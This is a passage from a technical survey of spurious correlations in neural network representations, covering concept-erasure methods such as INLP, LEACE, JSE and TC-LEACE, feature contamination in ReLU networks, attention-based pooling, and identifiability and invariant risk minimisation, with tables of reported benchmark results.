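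Without noise, a threshold at zero still classifies every bird in the example correctly. With noise, errors should move from the rare combinations to the common ones, because the common ones lie only 0.1 from the threshold and the rare ones lie 1.9 from it. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues found this pattern in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2024). They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with 90% agreement, removed the background in several ways, refitted the output layer and tested on balanced data.

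| Removal method | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 77.5% | 72.9% | 92.0% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 89.8% | 92.7% | 79.7% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 91.1% | 95.4% | 78.6% |

Without removal, the network did badly on the rare groups. LEACE reversed this pattern and lowered worst-group accuracy. At 50% agreement, worst-group accuracy was about 87.5% with or without removal, as the example predicts. Holstege and colleagues suggest that the pattern reverses because features get mixed, and the example shows that erasure itself can mix them.

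INLP uses a classifier's weights rather than a difference of means, so in principle it could find the background direction alone. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested this in a setup designed to make it as easy as possible for a classifier to learn only the attribute's own features. The classifier still put weight on other features, because a correlated feature provides additional evidence. Holstege and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses a cow's horns to predict a grass background.

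Repeating the projection makes this worse. Once the background direction is gone, the bird type still predicts the background better than chance, so later rounds remove the bird type as well. Holstege and colleagues demonstrated this on synthetic representations of 20 numbers, one of them core and one spurious. When the two had a correlation of 0.9, so that their signs agreed about 86% of the time, average accuracy after INLP was 56%, compared with 84% when they were uncorrelated. A larger training set lowered accuracy further, because it made the link between the core feature and the spurious label easier to detect.

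### Estimating both subspaces together

Holstege and colleagues propose to prevent this by estimating the core and spurious directions together. Their method, Joint Subspace Estimation (JSE), fits two logistic regressions, one for the background and one for the bird type. It minimises the sum of their losses while keeping the two weight vectors at right angles.

In the symmetric example above, the condition means that mixing the two features no longer improves the overall fit. Tilting the background vector slightly towards u improves the background classifier, but the bird vector must then tilt away from v, which harms the bird classifier by the same amount. Real features are rarely so evenly matched, and each may occupy several directions, so JSE repeats the fit in two nested loops. The inner loop finds core directions and projects them out until none remain. The outer loop then accepts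 a spurious direction, removes it from the original representation and starts again.

The method uses statistical tests to determine when to stop. A direction counts as spurious only if it predicts the background better than a constant guess does, and better than it predicts the bird type. INLP lacks the second requirement. Both tests compare average losses, with the four groups weighted equally. An ordinary average would mostly reflect the common groups, where bird type and background are hard to tell apart. Holstege and colleagues found that using an ordinary average lowered accuracy when the correlation was high.

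On Waterbirds at 90% agreement, JSE brought accuracy in all four groups to between 88% and 92%. The next table compares worst-group accuracy across datasets at the same level of agreement. The spurious attribute in this version of MultiNLI is a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. The last row shows the results when the output layer was refitted with the four groups sampled equally often and nothing removed.

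| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |
| Balanced refit | 87.6% | 77.9% | 68.8% |

JSE clearly beat the other removal methods on images, but it did no better than a balanced refit, which also uses labels for bird and background. At 95% agreement it scored lower than the refit, with 83.3% against 86.4% on Waterbirds and 71.1% against 76.2% on CelebA. Holstege and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images in which the two features disagree. JSE did better on the synthetic data, with 80.3% against 73.9% at the highest correlation, but that data satisfies its assumptions exactly. Holstege and colleagues present interpretability as the method's main purpose, since it identifies which directions carry which feature.

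Another experiment tests more directly whether removal leaves the core feature intact. Holstege and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, only on sentence pairs without the exclamation marks, so the model should have had no reason to use them. Removing the exclamation-mark direction should therefore leave its accuracy unchanged. Accuracy stayed the same only with JSE. With the other methods, it fell more when the correlation in the data used to estimate the direction was stronger.

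The assumption that core and spurious directions are orthogonal has been tested only mildly. On synthetic data with an angle of 75 degrees between them, an overlap of about 0.26, JSE removed a little of the core direction and left a little of the spurious one, but still beat the other removal methods. Holstege and colleagues point out that the true subspaces need not be orthogonal if they are large enough to contain orthogonal parts that predict each label well. This argument may not hold for MultiNLI, where JSE's result was weak and they suspect that fine-tuning BERT makes the core and spurious features overlap.

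### Changing what gets erased

JSE protects the core feature but gives up linear guardedness. If it works perfectly in the example, it leaves c, which still predicts the background with 95% accuracy in the training data. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to keep both the core feature and linear guardedness. Their projection, which they call SPLICE and later papers call SPLINCE, removes all covariance between the representation and the spurious attribute while leaving the covariance with the label unchanged.

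In the example, SPLICE leaves (c − 0.9s)/0.19 along the direction u + 0.9v. This is the quantity LEACE leaves, stretched about fivefold. The 2025 paper proves that whenever two projections delete the same directions, linear classifiers refitted afterwards without a penalty make identical predictions. Stretching matters when the refit penalises large weights, since such a penalty favours large coordinates, as described earlier. With such a penalty, SPLICE had higher average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE on two text datasets at high correlations.

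The choice of projection also matters when the output layer stays fixed, as it usually does in language models. Holstege and colleagues examined how Llama 2 7B chooses between "he" and "she" after a profession, using one score for stereotype (plumber versus nurse) and one for factual gender (waiter versus waitress). Without either projection, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.85 and SPLICE to 0.79. The factor for the factual score fell from 15.71 to 12.14 under LEACE but rose to 24.27 under SPLICE. They have no theory of when preserving the covariance with the label helps, and they report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

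He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the conflict is unavoidable. Let q be the share of waterbirds, μ₁ and μ₀ the mean representations of waterbirds and landbirds, and m₁ and m₀ the average values of s for each. Let C₁ and C₀ be the covariances between representation and background within each bird type. Then

Cov(h, s) = qC₁ + (1 − q)C₀ + q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

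Global erasure sets the left side to zero. If bird type and background are correlated and the two bird types still differ in their means, the last term is not zero, so C₁ and C₀ cannot both be zero. The background must therefore remain linearly decodable within at least one bird type. In the example, the leftover quantity still differs by background among waterbirds, at 0.1 on water and 1.9 on land.

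They also derive how erasure affects a classifier. Suppose the classifier's scores are normally distributed with equal variance in all four groups, and that waterbirds score Δ standard deviations above landbirds on either background. Let β be the share of waterbirds among images with water minus their share among images with land, which is 0.9 in the example. Before erasure, if the background has no effect on the score, a random waterbird on water outscores a random landbird on land with probability Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After erasure, the probability is Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2). For Δ = 3 and β = 0.9, it falls from 98% to 58%. The rare combinations, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, become easier to tell apart.

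Their alternative, TC-LEACE, applies the LEACE formula to the covariances within each class, C₁ and C₀, and leaves the covariance due to the difference between classes. In the example, c is constant within a bird type, so both covariances point along v. Erasing v in this way leaves c(u + 0.9v), which depends only on the bird. Fitting the map requires labels for both features, but applying it to new images doesn't.

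He and colleagues designed TC-LEACE to let hospitals share representations of X-rays without revealing more than the diagnosis. They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays, with collapsed lung as the label and the presence of a chest tube as the attribute to hide. The label and the attribute were both present or both absent in 89% of images. After LEACE, chest tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers lost under LEACE, and kept the detectability of the tubes within a preset margin of the LEACE result. On 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, TC-LEACE helped mainly with the strongly correlated pairs.

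## The view that training entangles the components

In the erasure example above, the damage comes from the correlation in the data, not from the network. On the third view, the damage is worse in real networks because training itself mixes the components. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that neurons that learn a core feature also learn features unrelated to the label. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, attribute the mixing to a single layer found in many convolutional networks.

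### How a neuron absorbs noise

Zhang and colleagues build each training example from a set of feature directions m_j, all of length one and at right angles to one another:

x = Σ_core y z_j m_j + Σ_noise z_j m_j

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each strength z_j is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Only the core features change sign with the label, so the other features carry no information about it. Zhang and colleagues call these other features "background features", but here they count as noise because, unlike the backgrounds in Waterbirds, they don't predict the label. In the test data, the core features behave as before, but the noise strengths fall between −1 and 0. A linear function of the input can isolate the core features, which are enough to determine the label.

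The network has one hidden layer of m neurons. Neuron k computes ReLU(w_k·x), which equals w_k·x when that is positive and zero otherwise. The output f(x) is the sum of these values, each multiplied by a fixed weight of +1/m or −1/m. Gradient descent adjusts each w_k to reduce the hinge loss, max(1 − y f(x), 0), which reaches zero once the output has the same sign as the label y and a size of at least 1.

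Take a neuron with a positive output weight. Each example that activates it, and whose loss is not yet zero, adds a small multiple of yx to its weights. Since y² = 1,

yx = Σ_core z_j m_j + y Σ_noise z_j m_j

Every such example therefore pushes the weights towards the core directions. Along the noise directions, examples labelled +1 and −1 push the weights opposite ways, so these pushes cancel if both classes activate the neuron equally often.

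They stop cancelling as the neuron learns. Growth along the core directions lowers its response to examples labelled −1, until almost none of them activate it. An inactive ReLU neuron receives no update, so the subtractions end while the additions continue. The growth along a noise direction m_j is proportional to

E[(1[y = +1] − 1[y = −1]) · 1[w_k·x ≥ 0] · z_j]

where 1[·] equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. For a neuron that every +1 example activates and no −1 example does, this is half the average of z_j.

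The theorem says that, with high probability, a fixed fraction of the neurons end up in this state. After a number of steps proportional to m/(ηd₀), where η is the step size and d₀ the number of features, their weights satisfy

Σ_core μ_j (w_k·m_j) = ±Θ(1)  and  Σ_noise μ_j (w_k·m_j) = Θ̃(1)

Here μ_j is the average of z_j, and the sign depends on which class the neuron responds to. Θ(1) means the size stays between two positive constants as the problem grows, and the tilde allows for logarithmic factors. So core and noise contribute about equally to the neuron's input, up to those factors. With somewhat longer training, the training loss approaches zero, but the loss on the shifted test data does not.

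Linear networks avoid this entanglement because their neurons are never inactive. Examples from both classes keep updating every neuron, and since the noise has the same distribution in both classes, the additions to and subtractions from the noise weights continue to cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that the weight on each noise direction therefore stays at about its small random starting size, which is of order 1/√d for an input of d numbers.

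This contamination differs from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, because it occurs even when every feature could have its own neuron. It also occurs without spurious correlations, so balancing the data would not prevent it. If there is also a spurious feature, it can compete with the core feature and eventually suppress it, as *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for another two-layer ReLU network.

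### What the theorem leaves open

To see how serious the mixing is, suppose there are two core features and one noise feature, each with an average strength of 0.5, and one neuron for each class. The +1 neuron has weights m₁ + m₂ + n, where n is the noise direction, and the −1 neuron has weights −m₁ − m₂ + n.

| Average example | Input to the +1 neuron | Input to the −1 neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Label +1, training | 1.5 | −0.5 (inactive) |
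| Label −1, training | −0.5 (inactive) | 1.5 |
| Label +1, test | 0.5 | −1.5 (inactive) |
| Label −1, test | −1.5 (inactive) | 0.5 |

If both neurons were linear, subtracting one from the other would cancel the noise, just as combining c + s and c − s leaves only the bird type. With ReLU, one neuron is inactive whenever the other is active, so subtraction doesn't remove the noise. The components no longer simply add, which breaks one of the conditions of the three-part formula. If the noise fell far enough, the active neuron would also become inactive and lose the core information it carried.

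However, the example also shows that contamination does not always cause mistakes. The test examples produce a third of the usual response, but it still comes from the correct neuron. The theorem concerns the hinge loss, which penalizes any output below 1, so the test loss can be high even when the answers are correct.

The theorem also depends on the noise having a nonzero average in training. Otherwise, the growth term for the neuron described above would vanish. The test data reverses the sign of every noise feature, which is a severe change. Because the output weights stay fixed, the theorem does not cover last-layer retraining. If several +1 neurons mixed core and noise in different proportions, a new output layer might still cancel the noise.

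Zhang and colleagues relaxed some of their assumptions in simulations with 32 core features, 32 noise features and 256 neurons. ReLU networks again reached a low training loss and a high test loss, while linear networks reached low losses on both. Contamination also appeared with GELU, sigmoid and tanh activations, and when the label depended nonlinearly on the core features. It appeared even when the network was trained to output the core strengths themselves, which are the ideal representation for this problem.

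### Students of a robust teacher

That last simulation imitates an experiment on real networks. The teachers were versions of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions and that is unusually accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher but started from random weights. Zhang and colleagues trained it on ImageNet to reproduce the teacher's representation of each photograph. They then froze both networks, used ImageNet to fit a linear classifier to each network's representations, and tested the classifiers on ordinary ImageNet images and five shifted datasets, which include sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual settings.

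| Architecture | Teacher, ordinary | Student, ordinary | Teacher, shifted | Student, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 69.9% | 39.4% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 72.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 76.2% | 76.3% | 51.5% | 41.4% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 80.2% | 79.7% | 60.6% | 48.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.4% | 73.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% |

The four ResNet students matched their teachers on ordinary images but fell 8 to 12 points behind on shifted ones. They still closed about half the robustness gap between conventionally trained networks and CLIP. Zhang and colleagues infer that something in the training process spoils the features even when the training target is good.

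They also state that the students generally matched their teachers on ordinary data, but three of their own results contradict this. The vision transformer student (ViT-B/16) lost nearly 6 points on ordinary images. On DomainNet, which contains photographs, paintings and drawings, the student scored 77.9% on familiar styles, against the teacher's 87.0%. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the student's F1 score (a measure that balances missed animals against false identifications) at familiar locations was 32.3, against the teacher's 49.3. In these cases, part of the shortfall on shifted data must come from poor imitation. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from several hospitals, the student did match its teacher on familiar data, and lost only 3 points on slides from the new hospital.

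Even where imitation succeeded, contamination is not the only possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues argue that any spurious correlations in the teacher's representation would harm both teacher and student. But the student only has to match the teacher on photographs, and it may do so using different features. If the teacher recognises a cat by its outline, a student could produce nearly the same numbers from the fur. The student would then be relying on an ordinary spurious correlation between the fur and the teacher's output, and the two networks' outputs would differ on a line drawing.

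The pattern of losses fits this account at least as well. For ResNet-50, the student trailed by 1 point on new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, 11 points on sketches and 13 on artistic renditions. CLIP was trained on web images in many styles, whereas the student was trained only on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues dismiss this difference because an earlier experiment found that CLIP stays robust when images resembling the test sets are removed from its training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) weakens that argument by showing that the choice of training data changed CLIP models' robustness to sketches and renditions but hardly changed their robustness to natural photographs.

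Averaging accuracy over a whole benchmark can also conceal spurious correlations. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that on common benchmarks as a whole, higher accuracy on familiar data went with higher accuracy on shifted data, but that this pattern disappeared in some coherent subsets of the benchmarks.

More recent distillation results suggest that the choice of training target matters after all. In *Recursive CLIP* (2026), one student trained to match its teacher's intermediate activations reached 47.5% on artistic renditions, slightly above the 46.9% with the full set of training objectives. For a student that reuses its layers, the same method gave 17.0%, against 33.2% for the full set. The vision transformer student of Zhang and colleagues also had a lightly weighted term for intermediate activations, and it lost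 more than any of the others.

The direct evidence of contamination in deep networks is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that neurons in trained networks respond strongly to a few classes and weakly to the rest, as their mechanism requires. But in the later blocks of ResNet-50 and in every block of the vision transformer, this asymmetry was already present before training. They also trained one network on CIFAR-10 photographs with red borders added regardless of class, and another on the originals. The two networks' features differed visibly in colour. This suggests that irrelevant content can enter deep features, but the comparison was visual and did not measure any loss of accuracy.

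They conjecture that training on sufficiently diverse data leaves the noise in the representation but arranges it linearly. To test this, they used PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A linear classifier on CLIP's ResNet-50, fitted to the other three styles, scored 85.7% on sketches, compared with 76.5% for a ResNet-50 with standard training. Yet the style of an image was slightly easier to decode from CLIP, with an error rate of 0.19% against 1.02%. If the conjecture is right, large pretrained networks fit the second view better than the third. But the comparison is weak support, because the standard network's error rate of about 1% also indicates nearly perfect linear separation of the styles.

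### Swapping half of the picture

Chew and Wang study spurious features rather than noise, and they measure entanglement by intervention. Let f(x) be the output of any part of the network. Their Core Effect Percentage compares how much f changes when the core part of the image is replaced with the core part of another image, and how much it changes when the same is done to the spurious part:

E_core = ‖f(x) − f(x with a different core part)‖₁

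E_spu = ‖f(x) − f(x with a different spurious part)‖₁

Core Effect Percentage = 100% × average of E_core / (E_core + E_spu)

The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of absolute values. A score near 100% means the output depends almost entirely on the core part, a score near 0% means it depends on the spurious part, and a score around 50% means it depends on both.

Chew and Wang applied the measure to a ten-class version of Dominoes, in which the core picture is a CIFAR-10 photograph below the digit. The digit matches the photograph's class in 95% of training images. For example, 4,180 aeroplanes appear with a 0 and 24 with each of the other digits. The network was a ResNet-18 trained from random weights.

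| Network | Core Effect Percentage of predictions |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 81.6% |
| Last-layer retraining with an extra layer | 83.0% |
| Retraining the final convolutional layer as well | 85.7% |
| Attention-based pooling | 95.2% |
| Standard training without the correlation | 95.6% |

The last row is the practical benchmark, because changing the digit alters the output slightly even when digits never predicted the label. Last-layer retraining closed less than half the gap between standard training and that benchmark. The measure does not count errors, though. A new digit may shift all ten class scores without changing which is highest.

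### Does pooling cause the mixing?

Chew and Wang examined the last convolutional layer to find where the digit and photograph mix. This layer produces 512 feature maps, each a small grid that records how strongly one type of pattern appears at each location. In the standard network, most maps scored around 50% as a whole, but individual cells within a map often scored close to 0% or 100%. The same map could respond to the digit in its upper cells and the photograph in its lower ones.

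The next layer, global average pooling, reduces each map A_j to one number by averaging over its P locations:

h_j = (1/P) Σ_p A_j(p)

If half of the cells carry c and half carry s, their average is (c + s)/2. Chew and Wang conclude that this average is the main source of entanglement and limits what a new output layer can do.

The per-neuron scores do not show whether a linear map could separate the components. As with c + s and c − s, neurons that each score 50% may still combine to cancel the digit. Averaging is linear, so it makes separation impossible in principle only if all the feature maps weight the two halves in the same proportion, which they probably do not. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) showed that a network can still output an object's position after global average pooling, because the pattern of activity across channels encodes it. Shuffling the channels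 damaged this information much more than it damaged object recognition.

The 81.6% score is better evidence against a clean linear separation, because fitting an output layer to balanced data favors canceling the digit's influence, and the layer canceled it only partly. But Chew and Wang fitted the layer to 1,000 images. With 512 activations and ten classes, too little data or too much noise could have produced the same score even if the directions were linearly independent.

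### Pooling with attention

Their remedy, Deep Attention Reweighting, replaces the uniform average with a weighted one:

h_j = Σ_p a_j(p) A_j(p)

The weights a_j(p) depend on the image. The module learns several query vectors and compares each with the activations at every location. Locations that match a query closely receive more weight. A first attention layer adapts the queries to the image, and a second uses the adapted queries to extract the features. The module receives no information about position, so it cannot learn to give more weight to the bottom half and has to recognise core content by its appearance. Chew and Wang freeze the convolutional layers and train only this module and a new output layer on the balanced images.

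When they trained the module to name the digit instead, the Core Effect Percentage fell to 6.1%, so the module could extract either component from the same frozen feature maps with little of the other. This counts against the strongest version of the third view because, at least in this network, the mixing was reversible if the repair began one layer earlier.

The next table gives accuracy on minority-group images, which are all the test images in which the correlation fails. This accuracy is averaged over groups, so it is more lenient than worst-group accuracy. Spuco-Animals and Spawrious pair animals with backgrounds, and UrbanCars pairs types of car with both a background and a nearby object. All the networks were ResNet-18s without pretraining.

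| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | Attention-based pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

Attention beat last-layer retraining by 1.2 to 4.0 points on every dataset. Chew and Wang report that it also did better with a larger network, with pretrained weights and at 90% agreement. Extra capacity does not explain the gain, because retraining the final convolutional layer involves more weights and helped less on Spuco-Animals.

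The gains in accuracy are still small compared with the change in the Core Effect Percentage. On Dominoes, attention removed nearly all the avoidable influence of the digit, but accuracy rose by only 3.4 points and about a fifth of the minority images were still misclassified. Most of those errors must have another cause, probably that a small network trained from scratch recognises the photographs imperfectly. Chew and Wang acknowledge that the quality of the frozen features limits their method.

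### Attributes that share pixels

The Dominoes images favour any method that selects locations because their halves are separate. In CelebA, where hair colour and gender overlap within the face, the gain over last-layer retraining was the smallest of the six. But spatial separation cannot fully explain the differences in gain, because the gain on Waterbirds was almost as small even though birds and backgrounds occupy different pixels.

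Chew and Wang also used Colored MNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit is the spurious feature, to test complete overlap. Every pixel that shows the digit's shape also shows its colour, so no weighting of locations can keep one and discard the other. As expected, attention did about as well as last-layer retraining.

Features that share pixels can still have separate directions in the representation. In the coloured-digit experiment described earlier, refitting the output layer at 95% agreement performed nearly as well as training without the correlation. Colour may be an easy case, because an image stores it in separate red, green and blue channels and a filter can learn to ignore the differences between them.

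How much neurons specialise also varies between training runs. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) compared two ResNet-18s trained on Colored MNIST with different learning rates. It scored each pooled filter for its link to the class and to the spurious attribute, colour, and labelled the filter by the higher score. Class-dominant filters made up 55.4% of one network and 85.9% of the other. The networks did not differ in pooling, so pooling cannot explain the difference. A class-dominant filter may still respond to colour, so these percentages do not measure how exclusively the filters respond to class.

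Texture and shape are harder to separate, because both consist of patterns of light and dark in the same part of the image. *Shape or Texture* (2021) estimated how many dimensions of a representation encode each. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) made the same kind of estimate for a large pool of models. In the layer before the output, it attributed 18–27% of the dimensions to shape, 21–32% to texture, and 50–55% to neither. Models with more shape dimensions had fewer texture dimensions (a correlation of −0.91), and models that recognised objects better tended to have fewer texture dimensions. These shares must add up to 100%, and they do not show that any neuron responds to shape alone.

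Attention-based pooling helps little here, because an object's texture is visible almost everywhere its shape is. Last-layer retraining does not solve the problem either, since it achieved only about a fifth of the gain from full training in the experiment with stylised images described earlier. That result is consistent with shape being either entangled with texture in the original network or only weakly represented there, but in both cases the convolutional filters had to change.

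## The view that the split cannot be read off the network alone

On the fourth view, a network's activations do not determine how to split them. Many splits can fit the same activations equally well, and even when only one fits, the activations do not show which part is core. Neither more data nor a network that had learned every feature perfectly would help.

### Rotating two Gaussian factors

Let h = Uc + Vs, with no noise, and let c and s follow independent Gaussian distributions with mean zero and variance one. Rotating the two features by 45 degrees gives

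a = (c + s)/√2  and  b = (c − s)/√2

Each new coordinate gets half its variance from the core feature and half from the spurious one. The joint density of c and s is proportional to exp(−(c² + s²)/2). Since a² + b² = c² + s², a and b are also independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. The same activations therefore satisfy

h = a(U + V)/√2 + b(U − V)/√2

A user who sees only h has no reason to prefer c and s to a and b, and any other angle gives another split. Statisticians say that such a model is not identifiable, because different parameters produce the same distribution of observations. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that, apart from its mean, the distribution of n Gaussian variables depends on only about n²/2 covariances, which are too few to determine the n² entries of a mixing matrix.

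The Gaussian case is special because rotating independent features that are not Gaussian can make them dependent. If c and s are independent and each is +1 or −1, as in earlier examples, their four combinations form the corners of a square. After the rotation, b is zero exactly when a is not, so a and b are dependent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses such dependence to find the original features. Given a linear mixture of independent features, at most one of which is Gaussian, it recovers each feature up to scale, sign and order. Because the order is not recovered, ICA could return bird type and background without indicating which was which.

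### Nonlinear mixtures

If the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is too weak a condition even for non-Gaussian features. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction by Darmois that shows why. Take two observed numbers, x₁ and x₂, and replace x₂ with its percentile among examples that have the same x₁:

z = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

Percentiles are evenly spread whatever the value of x₁, so z is independent of x₁. The construction works equally well from any other starting coordinate, including any mixture of core and spurious features. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that infinitely many solutions exist whenever the mixing function is unrestricted. The construction assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution, so their order and origin carry no information.

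Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about disentanglement, the attempt to learn a representation in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor. Let z be a list of at least two independent factors with density p(z) = Π p(z_i). Their theorem states that infinitely many invertible functions f leave this distribution unchanged while satisfying

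∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere

A change in any single factor then changes every coordinate of f(z). A model built on z and a model built on f(z) can generate the same images, so a method given only images cannot tell the two models apart. The theorem covers independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. They add that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit.

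Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, a probabilistic kind of autoencoder, using six methods and seven datasets. The methods did not reliably produce well-disentangled models. The random seed and the tuning mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

The three-part formula is linear, which makes the nonlinear theorems less damaging to it. Anyone who accepts the formula and has independent, non-Gaussian features can use ICA to separate them. Real networks also don't always resemble the symmetric Gaussian case. In the rotation experiment described earlier, some neurons in two convolutional networks aligned partly with the bird or the background. Independence is harder to meet than non-Gaussianity, because a spurious feature is by definition correlated with the label.

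### When the factors are correlated

Suppose c and s are again Gaussian with variance one but have a correlation of 0.9. Their sum and difference are independent, and rescaling them to variance one gives (c + s)/√3.8 and (c − s)/√0.2. Another independent pair is c and (s − 0.9c)/√0.19. A method that looks for independent coordinates could therefore find the core feature c, but only alongside a coordinate that mixes c and s. It could never return both c and s, because they are not independent.

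Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, studied models that assume independent coordinates. They proved that if the true factors are correlated, and a smooth invertible map can turn their distribution into the one the model assumes, then the model can match the data perfectly only with entangled coordinates. For example, a model with separate, independent coordinates for bird and background would generate too many waterbirds on land. Training to match the data therefore favours entangled coordinates, whereas with uncorrelated factors it favours neither kind.

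To measure the effect, Träuble and colleagues trained the same six kinds of autoencoder on simple images in which two factors were correlated. They varied the strength of the correlation by changing the typical gap between the two factors, measured as a share of their range. A smaller gap means a stronger correlation. The table gives average entanglement scores for the correlated pair, where a higher score means the two factors are harder to separate.

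| Dataset and correlated factors | Gap 0.2 | Gap 0.4 | Gap 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D, two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Entanglement rose with correlation on all three datasets, but the rise was large only on Shapes3D. There, models trained on strongly correlated data typically used one coordinate for size and angle changing together and another for them changing in opposite directions, much like the sum and difference above.

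Wang and Jordan replace independence with independent support, a condition that correlated features can meet. It requires only that the range of possible values of one feature not depend on the value of the other. Waterbirds meets this condition because all four combinations of bird and background occur, though not equally often. The rotated coordinates a and b would violate it, since b can be nonzero only when a is zero. Wang and Jordan prove that features with a bounded range are identifiable without labels under suitable conditions. The approach cannot work at 100% agreement, when two of the four combinations are missing, or for the skin-lesion collection described earlier, where no malignant lesion had a coloured patch.

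### Data from several environments

Differences between data sources can also break the symmetry. If the Gaussian example has a second environment in which c has variance 4 and s still has variance 1, then c and s are still independent there, but the rotated coordinates a and b are not, because their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5.

Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch how this idea extends to nonlinear mixtures. Suppose the log-density of feature z_i in environment e is β_i(z_i) + λ_ei q_i(z_i), where only the number λ_ei changes between environments. The log-density of an observation is the sum of these terms plus a term for how the mixing function stretches space. Subtracting the log-density in environment 0 removes everything that the environments share and, up to a constant, leaves

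Σ (λ_ei − λ_0i) q_i(z_i)

Any two models that fit the data must agree on this sum in every environment. If there are more environments than features, and the environments vary enough, these linear equations imply that the q_i of one model are linear combinations of those of the other. Linear ICA can then remove the remaining mixing. This method recovers each feature only up to a function of that feature, such as its square. It also requires the features to be independent within each environment, which they are not in the Waterbirds training set. Researchers have proposed other assumptions, including restrictions on the mixing function and various forms of sparsity.

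Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, does not try to recover every feature. As *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) sets out the definition, a representation Φ supports an invariant predictor if one output layer w achieves the lowest possible loss in every environment at once:

w ∈ argmin R_e(w̄ ∘ Φ) for every training environment e

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and the minimum runs over all output layers w̄. Among the representations and output layers that meet this condition, IRM picks those with the lowest total loss.

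For example, suppose the core feature agrees with the label in 75% of examples in every environment, while the background agrees in 90% of examples in one environment and 80% in the other. The best output layer using only the background is 90% confident in the first environment and 80% confident in the second, so no single layer is best in both. The best layer using only the core feature is 75% confident in both. IRM therefore selects the core feature even though the background predicts the training labels better. This works only if the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are accurate, as with logistic loss, because the best yes-or-no rule using the background is the same in both environments.

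The main guarantee is for linear models. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes the original theorem as showing that a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments if Φ and w are both linear, the training environments are diverse enough and the data meet further conditions.

Training environments can differ and still not be diverse enough. Suppose one spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of examples in environment A and 80% in environment B, a second agrees in 80% and 90% respectively, and both are independent of each other and of the core feature given the label. The sum of the two spurious features then has the same relation to the label in both environments. When both favour a class, that class is correct 97.3% of the time. An output layer that uses the core feature and this sum meets the IRM condition and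 is 91.5% accurate in both environments. If each spurious feature agreed with the label in only 10% of new examples, the layer's accuracy would fall to 14.5%, compared with 75% for the core feature alone. A third training environment in which both spurious features agreed with the label 90% of the time would have exposed the problem.

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM can fail catastrophically unless the test data are similar enough to the training data. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, add that standard training should do just as well when the data are that similar. Environments can still be useful, but two or three of them do not guarantee that the invariant part is the core part.

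### Interventions and paired images

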